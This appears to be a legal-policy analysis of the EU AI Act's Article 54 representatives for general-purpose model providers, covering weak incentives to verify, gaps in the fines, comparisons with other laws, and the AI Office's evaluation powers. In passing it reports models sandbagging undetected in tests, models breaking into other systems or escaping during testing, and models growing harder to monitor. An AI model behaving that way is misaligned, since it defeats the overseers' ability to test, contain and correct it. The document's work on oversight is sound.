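The provider chooses the representative, pays it and can replace it. A thorough check takes time and skilled staff, and the representative can lose the client if it finds a serious breach. It therefore needs some reason to check thoroughly and report what it finds. For this, the AI Act relies mainly on a duty to resign.

### The duty to resign

Under Article 54(5), reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the representative must end the mandate if it "considers or has reason to consider" that the provider is breaking its obligations. It must then immediately tell the AI Office that it has resigned and why.

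The duty to resign under Article 54(5) applies to the provider's obligations under the whole Act, while the duty to verify covers only Articles 53 and 55. For example, if the provider also runs a chatbot and doesn't tell users that they are talking to a machine, the representative may have to resign even though it never had to check compliance with that rule.

The paragraph also has no threshold for seriousness, so a missing training-data summary is a breach just as a suppressed weapons test is. Read strictly, this would require representatives to resign over paperwork, but the word "acting" suggests the breach has to be continuing. A representative who spots a mistake and gets the provider to correct it quickly can probably stay. The word "immediately" applies to telling the AI Office about a resignation, so there also seems to be time to ask the provider for an explanation before resigning.

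The reporting duty has a larger gap, because it applies only when the representative resigns. If the provider ends the mandate first, Article 54(5) does not expressly require the representative to tell the AI Office anything. A provider could therefore dismiss a representative whose questions it dislikes and hire another. The outgoing representative has no express duty to warn its successor either. The EU's medical device rules at least require a handover agreement, which includes the outgoing representative where practicable.

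A resignation also removes the AI Office's local contact when the Office most needs one. Article 54 sets no deadline for appointing a replacement and doesn't specify who keeps the copy of the documentation, which must be retained for ten years, in the meantime.

### Why it can pay not to know

A representative must give up the client even if it leaves a damning test report unread in its inbox, because it still has "reason to consider" the provider in breach. But a report it never requested and so never received gives it no such reason. Each document it asks for therefore slightly raises the chance that it will have to give up the client. If it asks for nothing, it fails at its task of verifying, but that failure is much harder for others to notice.

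A simple model shows how strong this incentive can be. Let p be the chance that the provider is in breach, q the chance that a thorough check would find the breach, and c the cost of the check. Let V be the future fees that the representative loses by resigning, D the penalty for missing a breach, and r the chance that it has to pay this penalty. A thorough check pays for itself only if

p × q × (r × D − V) > c

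Suppose, for illustration, that p is 20%, q is 50%, the check costs €50,000 and the lost fees come to €100,000. The expected penalty for missing a breach, r × D, would have to exceed €600,000 for checking to save the representative money. If one missed breach in four led to a penalty, the penalty would have to be more than €2.4 million. With no penalty, the representative would lose an average of €60,000 by checking, made up of €50,000 for the check and €10,000 from the one-in-ten chance of losing €100,000 in fees.

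The model's predictions are too pessimistic for providers that want a real check, though these are the providers that need checking least. Such a provider would pay for the work and fix what the representative found, so the representative would lose neither the €50,000 nor the client.

Commercial representatives also have to attract clients, which might be hard for a firm known for reporting them. A subsidiary doesn't have to compete for clients, but it is even less able to resign, because its parent company can usually replace its directors.

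The European Commission is much stricter about the experts it appoints to evaluate models than about representatives. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it considers whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It also looks at any contracts between the expert and any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Every representative has a contract with the provider it is supposed to check, and a representative that is a subsidiary also shares an owner with the provider.

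### What a resignation would tell the AI Office

The duty to resign does give a representative some leverage. The provider knows that a letter from its representative explaining the resignation would strongly interest the AI Office, and that any careful replacement would ask what had happened.

Suppose again that 20% of providers are in breach, and that representatives resign with reasons from 10% of those providers and, by mistake, from 0.5% of the compliant ones. Out of 1,000 providers, that makes 20 justified resignations and four mistaken ones. A resignation would therefore raise the chance that a provider is in breach from 20% to 83%. If the representative did not resign, the chance would fall only to about 18%.

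The AI Office should therefore take a reasoned resignation very seriously and be almost no more reassured when a representative stays. If representatives started resigning over trivial mistakes to protect themselves, their resignation letters would also become less informative.

A representative's employees may also be able to report a breach when their employer doesn't want to. Article 87 of the AI Act (Osborne Clarke edition) applies the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of infringements, and Germany has added breaches of the Act to its whistleblower law. These laws help only if an employee has seen something worth reporting, which is less likely at a firm that avoids asking for documents.

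### The gap in the fines

No EU-level fine clearly applies to a representative who fails to do what Article 54 requires. Article 101 allows the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It doesn't mention representatives, and the Commission's procedural rules for these fines also concern only the conduct of providers.

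Member states impose the penalties in Article 99. Paragraph 4 of the amended text (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 99*) provides for fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaches of listed provisions. The list includes the obligations of authorised representatives "pursuant to Article 22", which covers high-risk AI systems, but it does not include Article 54. The representative of a company that makes hiring software can therefore face this fine, but the representative of a frontier developer apparently cannot.

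Some lawyers have read Article 99 more broadly. Friedl, in a Taylor Wessing article that covers both kinds of representative together, writes that representatives themselves may be fined because they count as "operators" and appear in Article 99(4)(b). An earlier Taylor Wessing chart, *Bußgelder der KI-VO* (2024), describes Article 99(4) as covering all duties outside Article 5, which deals with prohibited practices. But the chart also gives Article 22 as the provision for representatives.

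Friedl is right that the Act's definition of an operator includes a model provider's representative, but a fine under Article 99(4) also requires a breach of one of the listed provisions. His reading is correct for representatives under Article 22 but seems too broad for those under Article 54. Steptoe's *What Are the Risks in Case of Non-Compliance* (2024) divides the fines in a way that fits the text better, placing representatives for high-risk systems and for systems with special transparency duties under Article 99(4), and model providers under Article 101.

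A better argument for penalties rests on Article 99(1), which since July 2026 has required member states to set penalties for "any infringement of this Regulation by operators". The old text referred only to "infringements". Taken literally, the new wording includes a representative who breaches Article 54.

However, Article 54 is in Chapter V of the Act, and under Article 88 only the Commission may supervise and enforce that chapter. If an Estonian authority fined a model provider's representative, the representative could argue that the authority had no power to do so. The Commission's own power to fine covers only providers. A court might reconcile the two articles, but as they stand, a representative has little reason to fear a fine.

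The same amending law closed a similar gap for AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly. For these systems, Article 75c now allows fines for breaches of any applicable provision, "including those not listed in Article 99(4)". The lawmakers did not add an equivalent rule for representatives of model providers.

As a narrow exception, a representative might be fined for misleading a national authority. Article 99(5) provides for fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for giving national authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request, and it isn't limited to particular kinds of operator. It would not cover misleading the AI Office, which is not a national authority. In that case the Commission could fine the provider under Article 101, even if the representative had sent the reply.

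Even a fine under Article 99(4) might not deter a small firm much. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two limits. For a representative with a turnover of €2 million, that would be 3%, or €60,000, far below the €2.4 million in the example.

A foreign provider that appoints no representative, by contrast, risks a maximum fine of at least €15 million. The law gives providers a much stronger reason to appoint a representative than it gives the representative to check anything.

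### National penalties in Germany and Ireland

Member states can write their own penalty rules, but the German and Irish laws of July 2026 do not clearly close the gap.

The German law took effect on 29 July, the day after its publication, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026). The official text, Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), applies to AI systems, not general-purpose models. It sets the procedure for the fines in Article 99(3) to (5) and adds fines of up to €50,000 for some breaches that Article 99 doesn't list, such as withholding documents about a high-risk system. The added fines don't cover breaches of Article 54.

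If a representative in Germany goes out of business, the law requires whoever winds it up to keep the documentation for high-risk systems available. No matching rule covers the documentation for a general-purpose model.

Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas, passed the *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* on 21 July. The law lets an official who suspects a breach start the process that leads to a fine, but only for breaches listed in Article 99(3) to (5), so it also leaves out Article 54. It takes effect only when a minister orders it to, and the minister can set different dates for different parts.

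Neither law determines the rules elsewhere. The rules for SpaceXAI's representative in Tallinn depend on Estonian law, and any Estonian fine for breaching Article 54 would still have to be compatible with the Commission's exclusive power to enforce Chapter V.

### How other laws treat representatives

A fine is only one way to hold a representative accountable for its work. EU laws on privacy, online platforms and medical devices differ widely on whether a representative is liable for the company it represents.

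The leading privacy case is *Rondon v LexisNexis Risk Solutions* (2021). World Compliance, an American company, kept a database of profiles that banks and other firms used to screen customers for links to crime. Baldo Sansó Rondón objected to his profile and sued the company's GDPR representative, LexisNexis Risk Solutions UK, instead of the company itself. The High Court of England and Wales struck out the claim.

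A recital of the GDPR gave Rondón some support. It describes representatives as subject to enforcement proceedings if the company breaks the rules. The judge did not think this was enough. She reasoned that if lawmakers had wanted to make representatives liable for the companies they represent, they would have written it clearly in the articles. She still saw the representative as more than a postbox, because it has duties of its own.

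An English judgment does not bind courts in the EU, but the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, had taken much the same view in 2019. The reasoning also fits the AI Act well, since Article 54 does not expressly make the representative liable for the provider's breaches. Under it, the representative would still be responsible for its own tasks, which include verifying. A court could therefore find that the representative had failed at those tasks without holding it liable for what the provider did.

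Under Article 13(3) of the Digital Services Act, authorities can hold a platform's legal representative liable for breaches of the Act, in addition to the platform.

The Medical Devices Regulation is stricter still about compensation. Under Article 11(5), if a manufacturer outside the EU has not met its obligations, its representative is "jointly and severally" liable with the manufacturer for defective devices. An injured patient can then claim the full amount from the representative, who must try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

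A similar rule may soon apply to some AI products. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. The directive defines a representative broadly, as someone in the EU with a manufacturer's written mandate to carry out specified tasks. An Article 54 representative seems to fit this definition, at least when the provider also sells the model as finished software, but a court would have to confirm this.

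The directive covers harm to individuals, such as injuries, damaged property and lost data. It does not impose liability for a late incident report or a badly designed evaluation that harmed nobody.

| Law | What the representative can be liable for | What the same rule would mean for a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as read in *Rondon* | Its own duties, such as keeping records | It answers for failing to verify, but not for the provider's breaches |
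| Digital Services Act, Article 13(3) | The platform's breaches as well | It could pay for a missing evaluation or a late incident report |
| Medical Devices Regulation, Article 11(5) | Harm from defective devices, if the foreign manufacturer broke its obligations | It could have to compensate people whom the model harmed |
| Product Liability Directive | Harm from defective products, including software | It may already be liable for some harm from models released after 9 December 2026 |

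### Who would still take the job

A small firm that is liable for a frontier developer's breaches could owe far more than it can pay. If the developer had a turnover of €20 billion, a fine of 3% of turnover would be €600 million. A representative with assets of €2 million would go bankrupt long before it paid that, so raising its liability from €2 million to €600 million would hardly change its behaviour.

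However, higher liability could change who takes the job. A careful firm with an office and other clients to protect might refuse it, while a company with no assets could still accept because it would have little to lose. Among firms that could pay if held liable, the most likely candidates are the developers' own subsidiaries and large professional firms with insurance. The professional firms would probably charge much more than representatives do now.

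Experience under the Digital Services Act suggests that liability would not deter every representative. Telegram, which is not a low-risk client, found a commercial firm in Brussels to represent it despite the liability in Article 13(3). The firm may have priced the risk carefully, or it may doubt that anyone will enforce the rule.

The rule for medical devices seems the best fit for a representative whose main task is to verify, because it makes the representative liable only if the manufacturer has broken its obligations. A representative can protect itself by checking that the manufacturer has met them. It can also ask about insurance, since the regulation requires manufacturers to have enough financial cover for possible claims.

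But a faulty hip implant harms one patient at a time, whereas the AI Act's rules on systemic risk concern much larger-scale harm. Insurers might refuse to cover such harm or limit coverage to far less than the possible damage. A cap on the representative's liability could keep the work insurable, but it would have to be high enough to make a careful check worth paying for. The provider could weaken that incentive by agreeing in its contract to reimburse whatever the representative has to pay.

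### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP breast implants

Medical devices also provide a warning about checkers with more power than an AI representative. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants for hundreds of thousands of women worldwide. For years it secretly filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel.

EU law required PIP to have an outside body assess its implants, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company. TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP's quality system and made eight announced visits to its premises between 1998 and 2008. During those years it never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested, according to the facts before the EU's Court of Justice.

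Staff at PIP could hide the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived and show them paperwork for the approved gel. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, when they visited the factory after reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone. In case C-219/15, decided in February 2017, the Court of Justice held that assessment bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, they had to take all the steps necessary to do their job. The court left the conditions under which patients could claim compensation to national law.

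Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim a few months later. The French courts took longer and disagreed. A court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that ruling in 2015, and France's highest civil court set aside the reversal in 2018. In May 2021, the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

TÜV Rheinland was right to maintain that PIP had deceived it too, but a check that works only on honest manufacturers is of limited use. TÜV Rheinland had technical staff and access to the factory, and an AI representative may have neither. An AI provider could leave a test result out of a file much more easily than PIP could hide barrels of silicone during announced visits.

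Like Article 54(5), the court's ruling requires the checker to act once it has evidence of a problem. This is a weakness in both, because a checker that examines less is less likely to have to act. But Article 54 adds an express duty to verify, which makes it harder to defend a representative who never checked. The threat of compensation was also too distant to help the women with PIP implants, since the Paris ruling came more than a decade after the fraud was discovered.

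The EU later tightened the rules for assessment bodies. Under the Medical Devices Regulation, these bodies must visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples, but manufacturers still choose and pay the body that assesses them.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in Gujarat, India, tested what happens when companies no longer choose and pay their own inspectors. Certain factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to change this system for a randomly chosen group of factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

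The experiment lasted two years and covered 473 factories. About half kept the usual system, in which they picked their auditor and negotiated the fee. For the others, the researchers made several changes:

- they assigned the auditors at random;
- they paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund;
- they sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements without warning the auditors, which they called back-checks;
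- in the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the usual system, the auditors' reports were badly wrong. On one common measure of particles in factory smoke, they reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit, while the back-checks found that 59% did. Many reported readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors were choosing numbers that let their clients pass.

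Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. More honest reports apparently gave factories a reason to pollute less. They cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how much pollution typically varied between factories), and the factories that polluted most made the largest cuts.

Some auditors worked for factories in both groups. They reported more truthfully under the new system but continued to slant their reports for clients who paid them directly. This is strong evidence that they had the skill to measure pollution correctly, and they did so when their income no longer depended on pleasing the factory.

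The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced most of them together. Random assignment and central payment removed the auditors' reason to please the client, and the back-checks made false reports risky. A regulator that copied only the central payment might get a smaller improvement.

As in the old system in Gujarat, an AI representative is paid by a client that would like good news. The Gujarat results suggest that independent payment and a real chance of a second check could make representatives more willing to report problems. Unlike in Gujarat, the representative now reports to the AI Office only when it resigns or when the Office asks, so it can usually keep its client without lying if it avoids finding out about problems.

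The Gujarat auditors could also measure chimney emissions themselves. If the AI Office assigned representatives at random and paid them from a central fund, they would have less reason to protect the provider, but most would still be reading documents that the provider had written.

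## What the regulator can demand and what is left for the representative

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information from any provider of a general-purpose model, test the model itself and require changes, so it does not have to rely only on documents that the provider wrote. Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, describes these powers in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) as escalating steps that the Office can take one after another.

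### From a letter to a recall

Under Article 91, the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can demand the technical documentation, the Model Report and other material that shows whether the provider complies. A provider that ignores the demand or sends misleading answers risks a fine. A representative can ask for much the same documents because the provider has to "enable" its work. If the provider refuses, the representative can only argue, resign and tell the AI Office.

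*Article 92* allows the Commission to evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, a body of officials from the member states. It may do so only to check compliance, if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, for example after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Article 91 condition applies only to compliance checks, so the AI Office could in principle test a model that worried it without first requesting information.

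Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the provider to comply, to reduce a risk or, in the most serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Christoph points out that a provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding before closing the matter. EU competition law works in a similar way.

The representative has a small part in an evaluation. If the AI Office asks for information, the provider "or its representative" must supply it. But if the AI Office asks for access to a company's model, Article 92 says that the people who represent the company by law or under its statutes, such as its directors, must provide it. SpaceXAI's representative in Tallinn could pass on answers about Grok, but somebody in Palo Alto would have to give the AI Office access to the model. The drafters seem to have assumed that a representative would not have access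 to the model and so could not provide it.

### Access like an employee's

Article 92 mentions interfaces, source code and other "appropriate technical means", terms that were open to dispute. The European Commission settled much of their meaning in July 2026 with Implementing Regulation 2026/1755. The Commission can now ask for the model's weights, its source code, the systems that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. The access may include everything that the provider's own employees can use, and the wording allows for more.

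Each decision must specify the kind of access and a deadline, and may set a minimum speed. Without a minimum speed, a provider could grant access through a connection too slow to finish a test of an AI agent, which can involve thousands of long runs.

Uuk's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, explains why an interface is not enough. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 model in 2025, it warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning the model could have underperformed on purpose without METR noticing. Uuk also wanted the Commission to have an express right to access versions of a model without safeguards. The final text does not mention such versions, but employee-level access should include them wherever the provider's staff can use them.

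The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging that would record the evaluation, as far as needed to keep the tests confidential. A representative who tests the public service has no such protection.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It may choose them through an open call, from a standing list or directly from the scientific panel. Recent contracts with AI providers count against an expert but do not automatically disqualify them. Uuk found these criteria weaker than those of comparable EU agencies. The final regulation requires each expert to declare their interests, a requirement he had found missing from the draft. The provider can object to an expert, but the Commission decides.

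In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and evidence that on its face shows an infringement. The regulation provides for these orders only "before opening proceedings". Uuk called this limit arbitrary, and it does seem odd that the Commission could lose its fastest tool by formally opening a case. It would then have to rely on Article 93.

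| | AI Office | Representative |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Demands them by a deadline, with a fine for refusal | Asks for them, relying on the mandate and the word "enable" |
| The model | Can get weights, source code and hosting systems | Has the public service, unless the mandate grants more |
| Secrecy of tests | Can have logging switched off | Has to assume that the provider is watching |
| Outside experts | Appoints them after examining their ties to providers | Has to find them and pay them, or persuade the client to pay |
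| Trade secrets | Has confidentiality duties in law | Has whatever duties the contract contains |
| Serious faults | Can require a fix or a recall, and impose a fine | Can press the client, then resign and report |
| Unreleased models | Has disputed powers | Can examine them if the provider agrees |

A representative might do better than the AI Office only with unreleased models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A provider could therefore argue that the AI Office has no power to evaluate a model the provider has not released. The power to keep a model off the market suggests that the Commission sees some role for itself before release, but no court has ruled on this.

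A mandate is a contract, so it could also cover unreleased models. That would be valuable because METR's estimate of Anthropic's research speed depended on internal scores from such models. However, a provider has little reason to give its representative more than it must give the AI Office.

### Enforcement so far

The AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", according to an official FAQ quoted by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The firm expects these dialogues to continue now that the Office has formal powers. Mätzler, whose own firm, Prighter, represents several providers and so could observe the Office's approach, writes that it was very cooperative until August.

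On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests, each titled "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety advice, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. Some providers received no such request, because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

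News reports differ on how many companies had to answer questions about safety. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) quotes a spokesman as saying that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests about safety, security and training. Euractiv reports that the questions sent to more than 30 companies were about copyright. Probably only the developers of the most advanced models had to answer the safety questions, which would fit Mätzler's account.

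A representative who had verified compliance with Article 55 would already have had many of the answers on file. Some of the copyright requests went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data. Any foreign developer among them should have had a representative who noticed the missing summary, since checking for one takes a few minutes.

In October, the AI Office went back to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported the Commission's questions on 12 October. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming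 harder to monitor. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews story, adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the rules extend to models that escape during testing. The companies can cite the research exemption. That argument looks stronger for the unreleased OpenAI model involved in the attack on Hugging Face than for models that customers could already use.

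Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations in December or January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

So the Commission had apparently not begun an evaluation with access to either company's models by early December. There is no public sign of one at any other provider either, but this is weaker evidence because the implementing regulation does not require the Commission to announce evaluations or publish their results. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to its Mythos model earlier in 2026, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, but this was a voluntary offer to a different body.

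Representatives seem to have mainly passed documents to the regulator. The European Commission lets them submit incident reports, safety frameworks and Model Reports for their clients through EU SEND, its secure document system. Mätzler's account shows that at least one commercial representative closely observed the supervision of its clients. But OpenAI and Anthropic say they need no representative, so we can't tell from the most serious case so far whether a representative would have noticed the problem.

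### Who would do the testing

The AI Office has grown, though perhaps not as fast as its task. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that in 2025 the office had more than 125 staff but still lacked a head for its safety unit and a lead scientific adviser. It had hired some strong technical people, including some from Google and Britain's AI Security Institute, and has since appointed the adviser. By June 2026, Virkkunen counted more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit, most with technical backgrounds.

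Later figures do not match these exactly, probably because they count different teams and posts. Stan's figure of 36, from late July, was for the unit that evaluates models. Three days later, McNeil reported in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Politis reported in *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* that the two units that enforce the rules had 71 people in total, with about 40 more posts expected during 2027.

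Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, judged the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Even if the Commission fills all 40 posts, the two units will have about 111 people, and they also have other work. The July 2026 amendments to the Act put the AI Office in charge of some AI systems as well as models.

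METR's project on research speed at Anthropic took about 27 weeks of full-time work. As a rough estimate, if 12 of the 36 people in the evaluation unit did only projects of this size, each working 44 weeks a year, they would have 528 weeks of work, enough for about 19 projects. That could cover each leading developer at least once a year. But METR studied one question at one company, while Article 55 raises dozens of questions, and a developer may release several models in a year.

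The Office can also buy help. The European Commission has invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, including a contract for evaluating agents. But Christoph considers qualified independent evaluators even scarcer than the Office's own staff, so money will not solve the whole problem.

In November 2026, the AI policy organisations The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain sent an open letter to the EU's heads of government, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's newsletter, they argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, for instance about computing power and test results, and to follow its information requests with evaluations, fines and recalls where necessary.

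The Act already gives the representative the job of verifying compliance, but the letter's signatories evidently do not think this is happening, at least not in a way the public can rely on. There are several better ways to divide the work.

### Leaving verification to the AI Office

Lawmakers could remove the verification duty from Article 54 and have the representative only keep documents and act as a contact. This would bring the law close to what commercial firms already sell. It would also be more honest, because nobody could mistake a representative's silence for a sign that an expert had checked the model.

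The AI Office would then carry the whole burden. It would also lose most of the warnings that a representative's resignation might provide, since a firm that only stores files would rarely have "reason to consider" that the provider is breaching its obligations. The representative would also have a weaker claim to see internal documents, because the provider has to enable only the tasks in the mandate.

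Providers would probably welcome a lighter role for the representative but dislike being inspected instead. Weights are a frontier developer's most valuable secret, and every extra person with access could leak them. The Commission can reasonably answer that it must consider an expert's security arrangements before appointing them, that the expert has a legal duty of confidentiality, and that inspectors can study weights on the provider's own servers without taking a copy. Some risk remains, but a few inspectors working on site pose less of it than representatives across Europe holding copies of the weights.

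The reform would go too far if it also covered Article 53, since the August requests suggest that someone should be checking for missing training-data summaries. A better version would leave Article 53 with the representative and give the AI Office only the safety duties in Article 55. Even that would make sense only once the Office was evaluating models, because before then it would remove a weak check without replacing it.

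### Passing on evaluators' full reports

A provider could agree in the mandate to have every outside evaluator send its full report to the representative and the provider at the same time. This would require no change in the law, and it would give the representative evidence that the provider did not write.

The representative could then make two useful checks with fairly little work. It could compare the full report with the Model Report to find results that the provider had dropped or softened. METR's comparison of the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report shows how much this can turn up. The representative could also list the evaluator's recommendations and ask what the provider had done about each one. The AI Office asked developers about this in August.

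The arrangement depends on having an evaluator, and the Code of Practice does not always require one. The provider also still chooses the evaluator. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back might write more cautiously if it knew the report would go to someone with a duty to inform the authorities. The representative would need perhaps a few days of a specialist's time for each report.

Providers have good reason to worry about the contents. A full account of how testers got past the safeguards on biological weapons is dangerous in the wrong hands, and a firm that represents several developers could leak one client's methods to another.

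The Commission's own procedure offers a way to handle this. A company under investigation may need to answer evidence that contains other firms' secrets. Its staff cannot read the unredacted files, but named outside lawyers and technical experts can, if necessary only at the Commission's premises. They may not pass on the contents. A representative could send one named expert to read the report at the evaluator's office. The evaluator could remove instructions that would help an attacker, as long as it said what it had removed and whether its conclusions depended on the removed material.

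Of the four reforms, this one probably offers the most benefit for the effort it requires. It would help a representative with incidents or cybersecurity only if the evaluator had studied them.

### A contractual right to audit

The representative needs records to check compliance with those duties. Its mandate could entitle it, or an auditor it appoints, to examine logs, interview staff and test versions of the model that customers do not see.

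Some of this is less technical than it sounds. Suppose the auditor picks 50 alerts at random from the provider's monitoring system and checks how staff handled each one. If staff mishandled 10% of all alerts, the chance that the sample would include no mishandled alerts is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. A small team could review the sample in a week or two and would almost certainly find a problem of that size, though it would miss any incident that never triggered an alert.

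A full audit costs more. Three auditors working for six weeks at an assumed €8,000 a week each would cost €144,000 per model. A frontier developer could easily afford this, since it risks a maximum fine of at least €15 million. A small provider might find it hard to justify.

Making the provider honour an audit clause is harder. If the provider refused an audit, the representative would have to sue its own client or resign. The AI Office could help by publishing a template mandate that includes an audit clause. It can already request copies of mandates, so it could ask a provider why its mandate lacks the clause.

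A developer might accept all this in principle but refuse to give an outside auditor access to its systems. Most of the audit would not need that access, because the auditor can ask about incidents and access reviews without the weights. Where tests do need the weights, the auditor can work through a supervised connection, and a fingerprint can help show that the tested version is the one on sale. Anthropic already lets METR staff work inside the company, so at least one leading developer considers the security risk manageable. But Anthropic knew METR well, and might be less willing to admit an auditor chosen by a representative.

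Audits by the representative could also duplicate the AI Office's evaluations. Some overlap would be useful, since the Office may review a provider only once a year, while incidents can happen at any time.

### Competence and independence by law

The EU could also regulate who may serve as a representative. A sensible start on competence would be the criteria Uuk suggests for the Commission's experts: experience in evaluating general-purpose models, familiarity with adversarial testing and a record of independent technical work. A sole practitioner with no technical training would then have to hire help to represent a frontier developer.

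He points to agencies that judge medicines and food as examples of independence. The European Medicines Agency restricts the use of experts who have worked for the drug industry in the past three years, and the European Food Safety Authority requires its experts to declare their interests from the past five. Both agencies publish the declarations.

Representatives' ties to the provider would prevent them from meeting such rules, so a workable rule would have to be looser. It might ban shared ownership, fees that depend on the result, and the sale of other services to the provider. The provider would still pay the representative, so the rule would reduce the conflict of interest but not end it.

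There are also too few experienced evaluators. If dozens of representatives each had to employ one, they would compete for staff with the AI Office and with the evaluators whose reports they need. Uuk faced a similar shortage when he proposed rules for the Commission's experts, and suggested ignoring their past ties to industry until August 2028. Letting representatives share outside specialists would be more practical than requiring each to hire its own.

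Foreign providers might object that their secrets are safer with a subsidiary than with an independent firm. That is probably true, but the firm does not need to hold the secrets if its specialists read them on the provider's premises. Foreign providers could also call the rule unfair, because Mistral would not have to pay for an independent representative in Paris. The best answer is to require every provider of a model with systemic risk to have a qualified, independent evaluator, wherever the provider is based, and to let the representative or the AI Office receive the results.

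That version would also be harder to avoid. If the law set strict requirements only for representatives, a foreign developer could name an Irish subsidiary as the provider, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, and would no longer need a representative.
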